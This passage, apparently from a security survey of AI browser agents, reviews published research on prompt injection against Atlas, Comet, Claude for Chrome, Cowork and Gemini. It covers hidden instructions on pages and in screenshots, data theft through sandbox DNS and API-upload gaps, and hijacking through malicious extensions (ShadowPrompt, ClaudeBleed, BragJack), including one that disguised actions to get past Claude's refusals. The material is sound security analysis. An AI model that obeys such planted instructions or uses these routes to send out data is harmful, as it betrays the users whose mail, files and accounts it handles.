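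The researchers describe their planted instruction as simplified, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that Atlas had no boundary between the two sites, but weaker evidence of how easily a criminal could fool its model. OpenAI's launch assurances covered running code, downloading files and reaching other applications, so the demonstration doesn't contradict them. Atlas ran no code of its own on the test pages, as OpenAI had said.

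Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack because their agents could read embedded content and type into pages, but all three refused the researchers' simple planted instruction. The models' training stopped the theft, so these browsers' isolation between sites was only as strong as their resistance to prompt injection.

Claude had the widest powers of the seven. It runs as an extension with access to every site and could insert its own scripts into pages. Like Atlas in agent mode, it could also read a password shown only as dots. In one demonstration, an embedded page got Claude to alter the page around it, but only after the user approved. In an FAQ updated on 15 April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution users against Claude for Chrome in particular.

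Brave, Edge and Firefox kept embedded content away from their agents, but none of these agents would type into a page. Firefox had the clearest boundary, since it sends the model only the text of the outer page when the user clicks a button. However, Edge's agent, Copilot, was the only agent that read other sites' tabs without asking. Copilot also replied that it could not control page elements, but Microsoft had announced Copilot Actions three months earlier, so the result may not describe Edge with that feature switched on.

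Atlas, Gemini and Comet combined facts from different sites in their stored chat history, which created a risk even without a planted instruction. The researchers suggest that an agent could answer an innocent question with a false telephone number stored weeks earlier from an imitation bank site, but they did not carry out such an attack.

The study measured agents' behavior, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether a refusal came from code or training. They tested versions from one winter on Apple computers. Microsoft gifts funded part of the work, and the researchers found Edge to be among the safer products, but they also reported that Copilot had free access to tabs. In the paper, they recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the advice in the later FAQ is to "proceed with caution".

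### Evidence of data crossing between sites

Trail of Bits, a firm that audits software for clients, had already carried out such thefts on several browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, describes attacks that entered through web pages, documents and an Instagram message. Agents leaked data from sites where the user was logged in, because the browsers attached the user's login cookies to the agents' requests. One agent silently logged the user into the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Limiting the agent to approved websites did not prevent leaks, because a request to an approved site can also carry data.

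The vendors had declined coordinated disclosure, so Trail of Bits named no products, and readers cannot set its results against any particular company's claim. Its proposed remedy is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent:

- An agent that has read nothing may contact any site.
- After reading content from one site, it may contact only that site.
- After reading content from two or more, it may contact none.

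This rule would stop theft between sites even if the model obeyed every planted instruction. It would also stop much of what people want from an agent, such as filling a shopping cart after reading a recipe on one site and prices on another. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term direction that needs more research.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (June 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley measured how often data crosses between websites. They built imitations of ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks and pharmacies, and five kinds where an agent might write something, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent did a routine job on a private site and then another on a site where an attacker had planted an instruction to disclose what the agent had seen. The team counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote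 exactly the data the attacker wanted.

The researchers ran Atlas and Comet by hand, three times on each of the 50 pairs of sites. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas, or 66%. Comet leaked in 61% to 67% of runs, depending on which of three models it used. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker can own the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where an attacker can only post.

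These rates are far higher than the ones vendors publish, partly because the test was harder on the agent. The private data was already in the agent's history, and the user had asked it to write something on the hostile page, so the attacker only had to change what it wrote. But the researchers tested Atlas and Comet only with attacks they had written in advance. An automated adaptive attacker did better against the open-source browsers in the study, raising the rate from 42% to 84% in one pairing.

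Comet refused the Washington researchers' simple instruction in the winter, but a few months later more carefully written instructions succeeded in most runs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented sandboxing or containment for Comet beyond its measures against prompt injection, so Perplexity had not broken a published promise of isolation.

Wang's team also recorded leaks with no attacker present. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, leaked in every run when a page embedded a private site and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box on that page. It is debatable whether this is a breach, since the user asked for the whole page to be summarized there. The team saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained a planted instruction.

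The paper proposes a guard, SOPGuard, that tracks where data came from. It labels each piece of text with its origins, where an origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (such as https), host name and port. Text that the agent derives from several sources inherits all of their origins. Before the agent writes text into a page, the guard checks whether the text has any origin other than the page's own. If it does, the browser halts and asks the user.

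In BrowserOS, the guard cut the violation rate to zero and lengthened tasks by 2% to 6%. The researchers detected no loss in the agent's usefulness, but with five runs per setting they could have missed a small one. The zero rate counts every request for the user's approval as a prevented leak, which is correct only if the user answers correctly. The guard also relies on the agent's own model to work out which sources a sentence came from, and the violation rate rose slightly when Wang and colleagues used an automated attacker to try to fool that step. *SPIDES* (October 2026) is a later proposal for controlling information flow in browser agents.

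Scanning pages for planted instructions was a poor substitute. In the same study, Perplexity's detection model, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of contaminated pages, depending on the kind of site, and wrongly flagged 7% to 39% of clean ones. None of the other four detectors had low rates of both errors.

Ordinary software flaws can break isolation without manipulating the model. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a 2026 paper by Lee, Keum and other academics in South Korea and the United States, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions. The researchers assumed the attacker had already taken over the process that displays a malicious page. In all nine products, that process could pass commands to the agent as if the user had typed them, or read stored data such as past conversations.

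That assumption is hard to meet, because taking over the process requires a serious bug in the browser engine. It is easier to meet in browsers with old engines, and Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. Lee and colleagues did not test Atlas, Comet or Gemini in Chrome. Engineers can fix such flaws, for instance by having the agent check where a command came from.

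### Google's design for Chrome

Roesner and Kohlbrenner observed that most developers of these browsers focus on preventing injection, and credited Google with discussing its architecture more broadly. In December 2025, Parker described two mechanisms that should still work after a hostile page has misled the main model.

The first, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that judges whether each action the main model proposes serves the user's stated goal, then approves or vetoes it. It receives only a description of the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly.

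The second mechanism, Agent Origin Sets, limits which sites the agent may read or act on during a task. One list holds sites the agent may read but not act on, and the other holds sites where it may do both. A gating function that receives no web content determines which sites are relevant enough to join either list. If an embedded advertisement comes from an unlisted site, Chrome withholds it from the model.

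Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the list of sites on which the agent could act, so the separate limit on reading was not yet in place. In the Washington tests some weeks later, Gemini read embedded content from another domain, which is consistent with Parker's account. The tests don't show that the gating function failed, because the researchers had asked a question whose answer was partly in the embedded page, and a working filter might have judged that page relevant. The researchers added that they could not tell how Chrome decides relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input.

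Even the complete design would permit some data theft. If a user's task involves both a mailbox and a public forum, both belong on the list, and data may pass from one to the other. The critic would then have to notice private information in a reply the user had asked for. Parker's description does not specify whether the critic sees the reply's text. Parker claimed only that the lists limit the risk of leaks between sites, and that the defences together make attacks "difficult and costly".

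Google later used firmer wording for business customers. On 4 August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that when someone tries to hijack the agent through an injection, "the Critic vetoes the action instantly", and that the browser stops a compromised agent from acting arbitrarily on unrelated sites. The post gave no error rate for the critic, which is a model and can make mistakes.

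The most serious outside finding about Gemini in Chrome concerned a different boundary, the one between extensions and the Gemini side panel. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products including a browser for businesses, found that a malicious extension with few permissions could take over the panel. The attacker gained the panel's powers, which according to Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini’s camera, mic, and file access* (2026) included reading local files, taking screenshots and using the camera and microphone. Google patched the flaw in January 2026. The details became public in March, when Paganini's *Chrome security flaw enabled spying via Gemini Live assistant* (2026) quoted the researchers' "High severity" rating. Neither the Palo Alto Networks researchers nor the Washington study directly tested the critic or the finished origin sets, so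 outsiders have neither confirmed nor refuted Google's main isolation claim.

### What sandboxes let out

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. In 2025 Anthropic gave the sandbox limited internet access, by default only to "package managers", the services programmers download software from, and a few other approved addresses. Anthropic wrote in its documentation that this setting "balances functionality with security". It also warned that an attacker could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

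One of the approved addresses was Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed in October 2025 that an attacker could use it to steal data. When the user asked Claude to analyse a malicious document, the attack uploaded a file containing the user's last conversation to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox had checked the destination but not whose account would receive the file. Anthropic first rejected the report as out of scope, then reversed that decision. Rehberger suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

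Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files on the user's computer, in January 2026 with the same gap. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report by the AI security firm PromptArmor, demonstrated the theft of a confidential loan document containing partial Social Security numbers. The attack began with an uploaded document that contained hidden text, and Cowork asked for no approval at any stage. In a post about the report, also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) explained that the list of approved addresses was meant to help protect users against this kind of theft.

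PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for its main demonstration, but in a second test it also extracted customer records through Opus 4.5. Two months earlier, Anthropic had measured a 1.4% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser. The two tests are not comparable, but PromptArmor's result shows why even a model that resists most attacks needs a sandbox.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic had first responded by saying it would update Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer that serves as its sandbox. By July, according to InfoQ (2026), a proxy inside the virtual machine accepted only the credentials issued for the user's own session, which is close to what Rehberger had proposed nine months before. InfoQ concluded that approving an address also approves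 every function available there.

The fix covers only one address. Rehberger had warned that other approved addresses might be misused in a similar way, and Pluto Security, which reverse-engineered Cowork, found that the proxy inspects only traffic to Anthropic's API.

A second gap in Claude's sandbox involved the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's numerical address. The sandbox blocked web traffic to unapproved sites but let DNS lookups out, and a lookup can carry a little data. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox*, from a company that sells security for AI agents, describes how instructions in a Google Drive document made Claude send out part of a user's chat through these lookups. Zenity reported the gap on 28 November 2025 and confirmed on 12 December that Anthropic had closed it.

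By 29 May 2026 the gap was open again because a newer deployment had undone the fix. This time Zenity Labs used it to run commands inside the sandbox from outside. Anthropic already knew of the reopened gap from another researcher and closed Zenity's report as a duplicate. A correct test result from December was therefore weak evidence about the product customers were using in May.

OpenAI's sandbox for running code in ChatGPT had a similar gap. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, reported that a single malicious prompt could make a conversation leak messages and uploaded files without the user's approval. The Hacker News (2026) identified the route as DNS and reported that OpenAI had fixed it on 20 February, with no sign that anyone had exploited it. In September, Check Point Research reported a hidden channel between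 different customers' accounts in the same sandbox. Both findings concern ChatGPT's code sandbox and don't show that Atlas's browser agent had the same gaps.

A sandbox on the user's machine must also keep the agent away from the rest of that machine. TechRadar reported in 2026 that Accomplish AI, a software company, had found a way for Cowork to escape its virtual machine and reach other files on a Mac. Anthropic reportedly acknowledged the finding without issuing a direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default, which removes the problem for most users but not for those who run the agent locally.

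Cowork's sandbox also does not cover web browsing. Pluto Security found that Cowork browses outside the virtual machine, in the user's own Chrome browser and with the user's logins. This is by design, and Anthropic discloses it. A customer who reads that Cowork runs in a virtual machine might still assume that the protection extends to websites, where only the Chrome extension's defences apply.

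## Claims that the user stays in control

When Claude browses in the user's own Chrome browser, no sandbox limits it, so a lot depends on the permissions and approvals the user gives. Other vendors rely on similar controls, most of which work only if the product can tell the user's commands from anyone else's. Between March and September 2026, security firms published four findings in which products failed to make this distinction.

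### What each control assumes

Site permissions limit where the agent works. At launch, Claude for Chrome had users grant permissions one site at a time, and Anthropic now also lets administrators on its Enterprise plans restrict the extension to approved domains. Permissions are a weak protection on sites that carry other people's content, such as webmail. Permission to use a site also covers both reading a receipt and forwarding it, so vendors ask users to confirm consequential actions.

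A confirmation protects the user if the product recognises that an action is consequential and describes it accurately, and if the user reads the request and is the one who answers it. OpenAI found that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, but this figure covers only whether the product recognised consequential actions.

Supervision depends on a person watching and noticing a wrong step in time. In Willison's test at his bank, Atlas did not always pause when the user looked away. Google and Microsoft say that users can interrupt a task, but this also depends on the user noticing a problem.

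Logged-out mode works differently because it reduces what the agent can do no matter who commands it, including the user. An administrator's list of approved domains has the same advantage.

The newest control is automatic approval, which became the default when Anthropic released its extension to all paying customers. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported the release on 27 August. A classifier, a model trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, reviews steps such as opening a new website or typing into a page, and blocks those that don't fit what the user originally asked for. This check is useful only if the request came from the user.

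### Who can command the Claude extension

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension (a small add-on program, such as an ad blocker). It accepts some commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, such as one that starts a practice task for a new user. Three of the four findings concern this connection between the website and the extension.

Koi, a company that sells tools for monitoring extensions, published an attack called ShadowPrompt in March 2026. The victim only had to have the Claude extension installed and visit a hostile page. The extension accepted commands from any address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from bots, made by Arkose Labs, an outside supplier. An old version of the CAPTCHA had a flaw that let the hostile page pass commands through it to the extension. Claude received them as if the user had typed them, and no permission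 request appeared.

In a demonstration, Koi stole a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. The firm said an attacker could also export the user's chat history or send emails in their name. The extension had more than three million users at the time.

Anthropic confirmed Koi's report within a day. In January 2026, before Koi published, Anthropic restricted the extension to commands from the exact address claude.ai. Arkose Labs fixed its component in February, and Koi retested both fixes and found that the attack no longer worked. Koi had a product to sell, but both companies accepted its report and changed their software, so there is little reason to doubt that the flaw was real.

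The January fix treated anything running on claude.ai as Anthropic's own code, but other extensions can run scripts there too. LayerX, a browser security firm, reported to Anthropic in April that the Claude extension checked which site a command came from but not which program had sent it. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed and published it in May. The attack worked only if the victim had also installed a malicious extension. LayerX's test extension made Claude share a private Drive file with an outsider, copy source code from a private GitHub repository and send emails.

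LayerX stressed that its extension needed no special permissions. That phrase is a little misleading because the extension still had to run on claude.ai, and The Hacker News (2026) later advised users to review any extension allowed to read or change data there.

ClaudeBleed also bypassed confirmations. The test extension supplied the user's approval itself, and LayerX concluded that Claude did not firmly tie each approval to one action. Claude still consistently refused some actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. LayerX reported that it got around these refusals by changing what the page displayed, so that sharing looked like a harmless action.

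Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported the issue, which gives LayerX's account some independent support. It also said that an upcoming release would remove the affected code. According to LayerX, the version released on 6 May instead kept the code and added approval requests in Claude's side panel, where other extensions could not click on them.

LayerX called this a partial fix. The new requests did not protect people who had turned on "Act without asking", the setting that lets Claude work without approvals. LayerX also found that a malicious extension could open a separate Claude session that behaved as if this setting were on, even when the user had chosen "Ask before acting". The user got no notice of the switch, according to LayerX, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover*. Anthropic did not respond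 when CyberScoop asked about the finding for *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*.

Also in May, Anthropic stopped the website from passing arbitrary text to Claude and limited the site to nine preset tasks. Three were practice exercises and three involved DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The last three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks. The Claude extension began a task when a button on claude.ai was clicked, without checking whether a person or a program had clicked it. As with ClaudeBleed, the victim had to have installed a malicious extension that could run on claude.ai.

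This flaw let an attacker do much less than ClaudeBleed had. The attacker could only choose from preset tasks, and in "Ask before acting" mode the user still had to approve before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* warned that an attacker could make Claude send emails, which goes beyond the preset tasks The Hacker News described.

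Manifold's second finding was that a setting in the side panel's internal address could turn off every permission check when the panel started. A warning banner did not appear until the session was running. Only the Claude extension could create that address, so attackers had no direct way to use it, but Manifold was concerned that a future flaw might give them one.

Anthropic closed both of Manifold's May reports. It said the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the simulated clicks and "remains open pending a complete fix". It defended the panel setting by saying the extension used it only for tasks the user had already agreed to leave unattended. By 9 June, Anthropic had marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved.

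In July, The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension, eight releases after the one Manifold had tested, and found both weaknesses still there. The reporters examined the code themselves, so this is stronger evidence than the press coverage of ClaudeBleed, which mostly repeated LayerX's account. As of 14 July, Anthropic had issued no patch or public advisory for either weakness. Its August announcement of the general release does not mention them.

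To limit what attackers could use, Anthropic reduced the number of addresses that could send commands, then added approvals, and then restricted the tasks that could be requested. Malwarebytes pointed out that this last fix did not change who could make requests, so an outsider still could.

### BragJack and agents in five products

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the security vendor Forever Security showed that the problem extended beyond Claude. His attack, BragJack, used one malicious extension against five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explained that in each product, the part of the assistant inside the browser takes orders from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. Extensions are supposed to be able to change web pages but not control the browser. Weizman's extension could also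 control the browser by taking over the trusted page.

The victim had to have installed the extension, which needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to alter network traffic. Ad blockers use the first. According to Forever Security's list, what the extension gained varied widely between products.

| Product | What the extension gained | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots and browser profile, but no control of the agent | Google fixed it in January 2026 |
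| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile and browsing history | Perplexity paid a bounty |
| Edge | Control of the agent | Microsoft fixed it on 2 July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | Opera paid a bounty |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | Anthropic paid a bounty |

The Chrome case is the Gemini side panel flaw that became public in March. The other four were new. Google's and Microsoft's flaws each have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. The other three do not, and The Hacker News noted that those findings rest on Forever Security's own account. The bounties suggest that Perplexity, Opera and Anthropic took the reports seriously, but do not show that they fixed the flaws.

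Microsoft seems to have judged the Edge flaw less serious than might be expected for one that gives control of an agent. STAR Labs (2026), a security company that catalogues such flaws, lists it as a moderate flaw that discloses information. Its severity score was 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for Chrome. Even so, the finding contradicts Microsoft's launch promise for Copilot Actions, "You're always in control", for anyone who had a malicious extension installed before July. Copilot could have started working without that user's instruction, although the user might have noticed and stopped it.

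Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls the technique "prompt forcing". Unlike prompt injection, it needs no planted text, because the extension gives the agent a complete instruction through the channel meant for the vendor. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the user's emails and sent them out.

On 4 November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a similar attack that reached beyond the browser. It used Claude Dispatch, which sends work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could make Claude Desktop run an attacker's code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. For example, a malicious extension on an employee's home computer could run code on their work laptop.

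The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported that the extension could approve Claude's requests through Dispatch, so confirmation failed here too. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman objects that other features, including Remote Control for the coding tool Claude Code, also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine. Those features exist to provide that connection, so Anthropic cannot simply remove it as a mistake.

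### Is a malicious extension already dangerous enough?

A vendor could reasonably reply that a malicious extension can harm the person who installs it with or without an AI agent. An extension with permission to read and change every website can copy emails while the user reads them. This objection does not apply to ShadowPrompt, which required only a visit to a web page, but it is relevant to the other three findings.

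The researchers answer that the agent gives the extension powers it did not have. LayerX wrote that its extension could "inherit the capabilities of a trusted AI assistant". An extension that can run only on claude.ai has no access to Gmail, Drive or GitHub, but LayerX's extension reached all three through Claude. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, similarly warned that a privileged assistant in an AI browser might let attackers "issue commands to the browser core itself".

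How much an extension gains from the agent depends on what the extension could already do. The gain was large with ClaudeBleed. It was also large in Chrome and Comet, where the extension gained access to files on the user's computer, and larger still with Dispatch. In Edge and Opera Neon, an extension that already had permission to change pages on every site would have gained less, because it could have read many of the same pages by itself. Even so, an agent that finds the right email and forwards it saves an attacker considerable work.

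The objection is also partly about likelihood. The Hacker News described the BragJack findings as demonstrations, with no sign that criminals had used them. LayerX argued that an extension with no special permissions would probably pass a store's review, but it reported no test of this. The disclosures show what a malicious extension could do with an agent but don't estimate how many users have such an extension.

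### Commands that a model has no reason to refuse

Anthropic's published attack rates come from tests in which a planted instruction competes with the user's task. ShadowPrompt instead submitted the attacker's instruction as if it were the user's task. Even a model that had resisted every injection in such a test would have had little reason to refuse, because carrying out users' requests is its normal function.

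Manifold's finding is the clearest example. Claude received Anthropic's own wording for one of the nine preset tasks, and the text was the same whether a customer or a malicious extension had started the task, so no amount of training could teach a model to accept one and reject the other. The attack worked with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. Manifold classified it as indirect prompt injection, following a widely used list of risks to AI applications, but The Hacker News put the bug "in the extension, not the model". The Hacker News's description is more useful because it identifies who can fix the flaw. Manifold proposed adding a single line of code to reject simulated clicks.

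A product can have a 0% attack success rate and, at the same time, a software flaw that lets a stranger control the agent. Customers need evidence about both to judge whether the agent is safe. Software flaws can also combine with the model's susceptibility to misleading content. In ClaudeBleed, a software flaw delivered the command, and a misleading page then overcame the model's remaining refusals.

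Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, distinguished bugs that vendors can fix from the authority an agent has while it works, which patches do not change. Borah argued that two rounds of patches in 2026 had produced "no reduction in exposure". That is an overstatement, since before January a hostile website could command the Claude extension by a route that no longer worked afterwards. But Borah is right that the next flaw of this kind will be as serious as the agent's access allows, however quickly vendors repaired the previous ones.

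### Approval by a person and approval by a classifier

There is little evidence on whether users read confirmations, and the four disclosures don't settle the question. In ClaudeBleed, the malicious extension gave the approval itself. The approval box that remained in Manifold's attack protects only users who would refuse. Malwarebytes cautioned that a victim might see only a brief, normal-looking permission request.

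Vendors seem to regard frequent requests as a burden. LayerX attributed the "Act without asking" setting to usability, since it spares people repeated confirmations. Anthropic's decision to make automatic approval the default suggests the same view. Neither is evidence that users were approving requests without reading them, but a user who faces dozens of requests in one task has a reason to stop paying attention.

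A classifier may well do better than a tired user at stopping planted instructions. Suppose a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest of the mailbox to a stranger. Forwarding does not match the request, so the classifier should block it, even if the user would have clicked "approve" out of habit.

A user is better placed than a classifier to catch a forged command. If an attacker's extension sends Claude a command to read the user's mail, reading the mail matches the request, so a classifier that compares the two finds no mismatch. But the user knows they didn't ask for this, and an approval box that appears while they are reading the news is suspicious in itself. Manifold rated the same flaw high-risk with the approval box in place and critical without it, which reflects the value of giving the user a chance to refuse.

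Automatic approval falls between those two settings, but outside researchers have not yet established where. Koi, LayerX and Manifold all published before it became the default. Anthropic's results for the classifier cover injection attacks, and its announcement describes no check on where a request came from. Users can switch back to manual approval in the settings, but they first have to know why they might want to.

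LayerX recommended that Anthropic verify the sender of every message to the extension and limit each approval to a single use for one specific action. Limiting approvals would make it harder for a malicious extension to approve actions on the user's behalf. Verifying senders matters more under automatic approval, because a classifier can check whether an action fits the user's request only after something else has confirmed that the request came from the user.

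## Claims that a flaw was fixed: Perplexity's Comet

When a vendor says it has fixed a flaw in a browser agent, it may mean that the demonstrated attack no longer works, that variants of it also fail, or that the cause is gone, so no attack of that kind can succeed.

Suppose a hidden comment on a forum page makes an agent forward a user's email to a stranger. The vendor has stopped the demonstrated attack if the same comment has no effect on the next version. The vendor has also stopped the variants if reworded comments and similar instructions in a document or an image fail too. It has removed the cause if the agent can't treat text on a page as a command, or can't reach the mailbox while it reads the forum.

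These claims need different evidence. Anyone who has the original attack can replay it. Testing variants takes skilled people who keep trying, and their failures don't prove that the next attempt will fail. Confirming that the cause is gone requires knowledge of how the product works internally.

Perplexity's Comet has the longest public record of reports and repairs among browser agents. It begins three months before the browser's launch.

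### The audit before launch

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet's assistant before release. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* explains that the auditors first mapped where data could travel. Browser profiles, cookies and browsing data were on the user's machine, while the chat and agent sessions ran on Perplexity's servers. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history connected the two, so an attacker who manipulated the assistant could use those tools to extract private data.

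In April 2025 the auditors used four techniques to extract a test user's Gmail messages. Each time, the user had only asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled. All four techniques relied on the assistant treating text from the page as if it came from someone entitled to give it instructions. One attack stopped working when the auditors made a trivial change to its wording, so a failed attack is poor evidence that a close variant would also fail.

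In a comment that Trail of Bits published with its account, Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". The account appeared on 20 February 2026, more than seven months after Comet's launch on 9 July 2025. Early customers could not know what the auditors had found or what Perplexity had changed in response.

Trail of Bits does not describe retesting the version that shipped. For Perplexity's response, it refers readers to a blog post and a research paper. The paper appears to be *BrowseSafe* (November 2025), by Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University. Perplexity may have built some of its defences earlier, but a paper from November can't establish which of them protected customers in July.

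The auditors also made five recommendations for companies that build such products. To address the cause of the Gmail thefts, they advised developers to assign separate levels of trust to their own instructions, the user's requests and outside content, and to give an agent only the permissions it needs. They also recommended planning for attacks from the start, testing systematically and screening what the model reads.

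### "This vulnerability is fixed"

Perplexity promised businesses "enterprise-grade security" in Comet, according to OODA Loop's *Perplexity’s AI-powered Comet browser has a vulnerability*. On 25 July 2025, sixteen days after launch, Chaikin and Sahib of the rival browser maker Brave reported a failure much like the ones in the audit. The attack began with a hidden comment on Reddit. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the attacker obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account.

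In Brave's attack, as in the audit, the user asked only for a summary, but text on the page redirected the assistant into sending out data from Gmail. Brave's attack was easier to deliver because an attacker could post a comment on a popular site instead of luring people to a new one. Chaikin and Sahib traced the problem to Comet passing page text to its model without separating it from the user's instructions, as Trail of Bits recommends doing. The weakness that let the auditors' attacks work was still there after launch, though Polley's statement may be true of those exact attacks.

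Perplexity acknowledged Brave's report on 27 July and made a first fix the same day. Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August another test suggested that a new patch worked, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note to the post saying that further testing had shown that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and that Brave had reported the problem again.

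Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and added that the company "worked directly with Brave to identify and repair it", PPC Land reported. If "this vulnerability" meant the demonstrated attack, the statement agreed with Brave's own test of 13 August. If Brave's later note is right, the fix did not cover variants of that attack. The note alone is fairly weak evidence, because Brave gave no details of the later test and competes with Perplexity, but other reports in the following weeks make it more credible.

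### Links, documents and screenshots

On 27 August 2025, LayerX, the security firm that later found the ClaudeBleed flaw, reported an attack on Comet that it named CometJacking. Comet let a web address start a conversation with the assistant, so a user who clicked an attacker's link submitted the attacker's request, even if the link led to no hostile page. In LayerX's tests, the assistant sent out the user's emails and calendar entries.

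Perplexity had a safeguard against sensitive data leaving the browser, but it recognised the data only in its original form. The safeguard failed because the assistant first converted the data to another format, which is easy to do.

According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That reply is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which emails reached an outside server. It also meant there was no fix for Perplexity to announce or for outsiders to test.

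Perplexity at first gave the same answer to ActiveFence, a company that sells testing and protection for AI systems. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes instructions hidden in a web page, and later in a Google Docs document, that made Comet's assistant show the user a false upgrade notice. The notice linked to a phishing page that could collect payment details.

Comet's protection was inconsistent. It caught some hidden instructions and refused to summarise the page. This kept the user safe but left the task undone. ActiveFence also found that Comet blocked its testers' early attempts, but that instructions began to work after the testers reached a usage limit. The firm guessed that Perplexity had switched them to a smaller model, but it couldn't confirm this from outside. If the guess is right, a fix that works for paying customers might not work for others, and a retest would have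 to cover every model in use.

ActiveFence submitted its report through Perplexity's public bug bounty on 16 September, and Perplexity marked it "non-applicable" on 25 September. ActiveFence published a post about the flaw on 6 October. Three days later, Perplexity reclassified the report as "Markdown/HTML Injection" and raised its severity. ActiveFence took the post down on 11 October to give Perplexity time to make repairs and republished it on 15 October. ActiveFence said it was still working with Perplexity to resolve the issue fully, and its timeline ends without a confirmed fix.

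The new label describes how the assistant displayed formatted content, such as links. A fix to the display could stop the phishing link from appearing without making the assistant less likely to follow instructions in hidden text.

Brave's next finding involved screenshots, which Comet users can take of a page and ask questions about. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib showed that text too faint for a person to notice could reach the model this way and direct the assistant's browser tools. Filters that clean up a page's text did not help, because the instruction was part of an image.

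Brave reported this on 1 October 2025, a day before Perplexity made Comet free to everyone, and published it on 21 October. Brave's timeline lists no reply or fix. Chaikin and Sahib found a related weakness in Fellou, another AI browser, and wrote that all these attacks resulted from the same failure to separate trusted requests from untrusted content.

In August, Perplexity said that a prompt injection vulnerability was fixed. On 22 October, its security team acknowledged in a post quoted by PPC Land that prompt injection was "an unsolved problem across the industry". The two statements are consistent only if "fixed" referred to a particular attack and not to its cause.

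### The dispute with SquareX

In November 2025 Perplexity changed Comet in response to a report by SquareX, a browser security firm, though Perplexity called the report false. The report concerned the hidden programming interface, listed in the AI Agent Index, that could run commands on the user's computer. The interface used MCP, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools.

Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* gives the fullest account of the dispute. SquareX found that two extensions built into Comet did not appear in the browser's list of extensions and could not be turned off by users. One of them could use the interface. Both communicated only with Perplexity's own web pages, so an attacker would first have had to compromise one of those pages, tamper with network traffic or replace an extension. In its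 demonstration, SquareX replaced an extension with an imitation, loaded by hand with the browser in developer mode, and ended up running ransomware on the machine.

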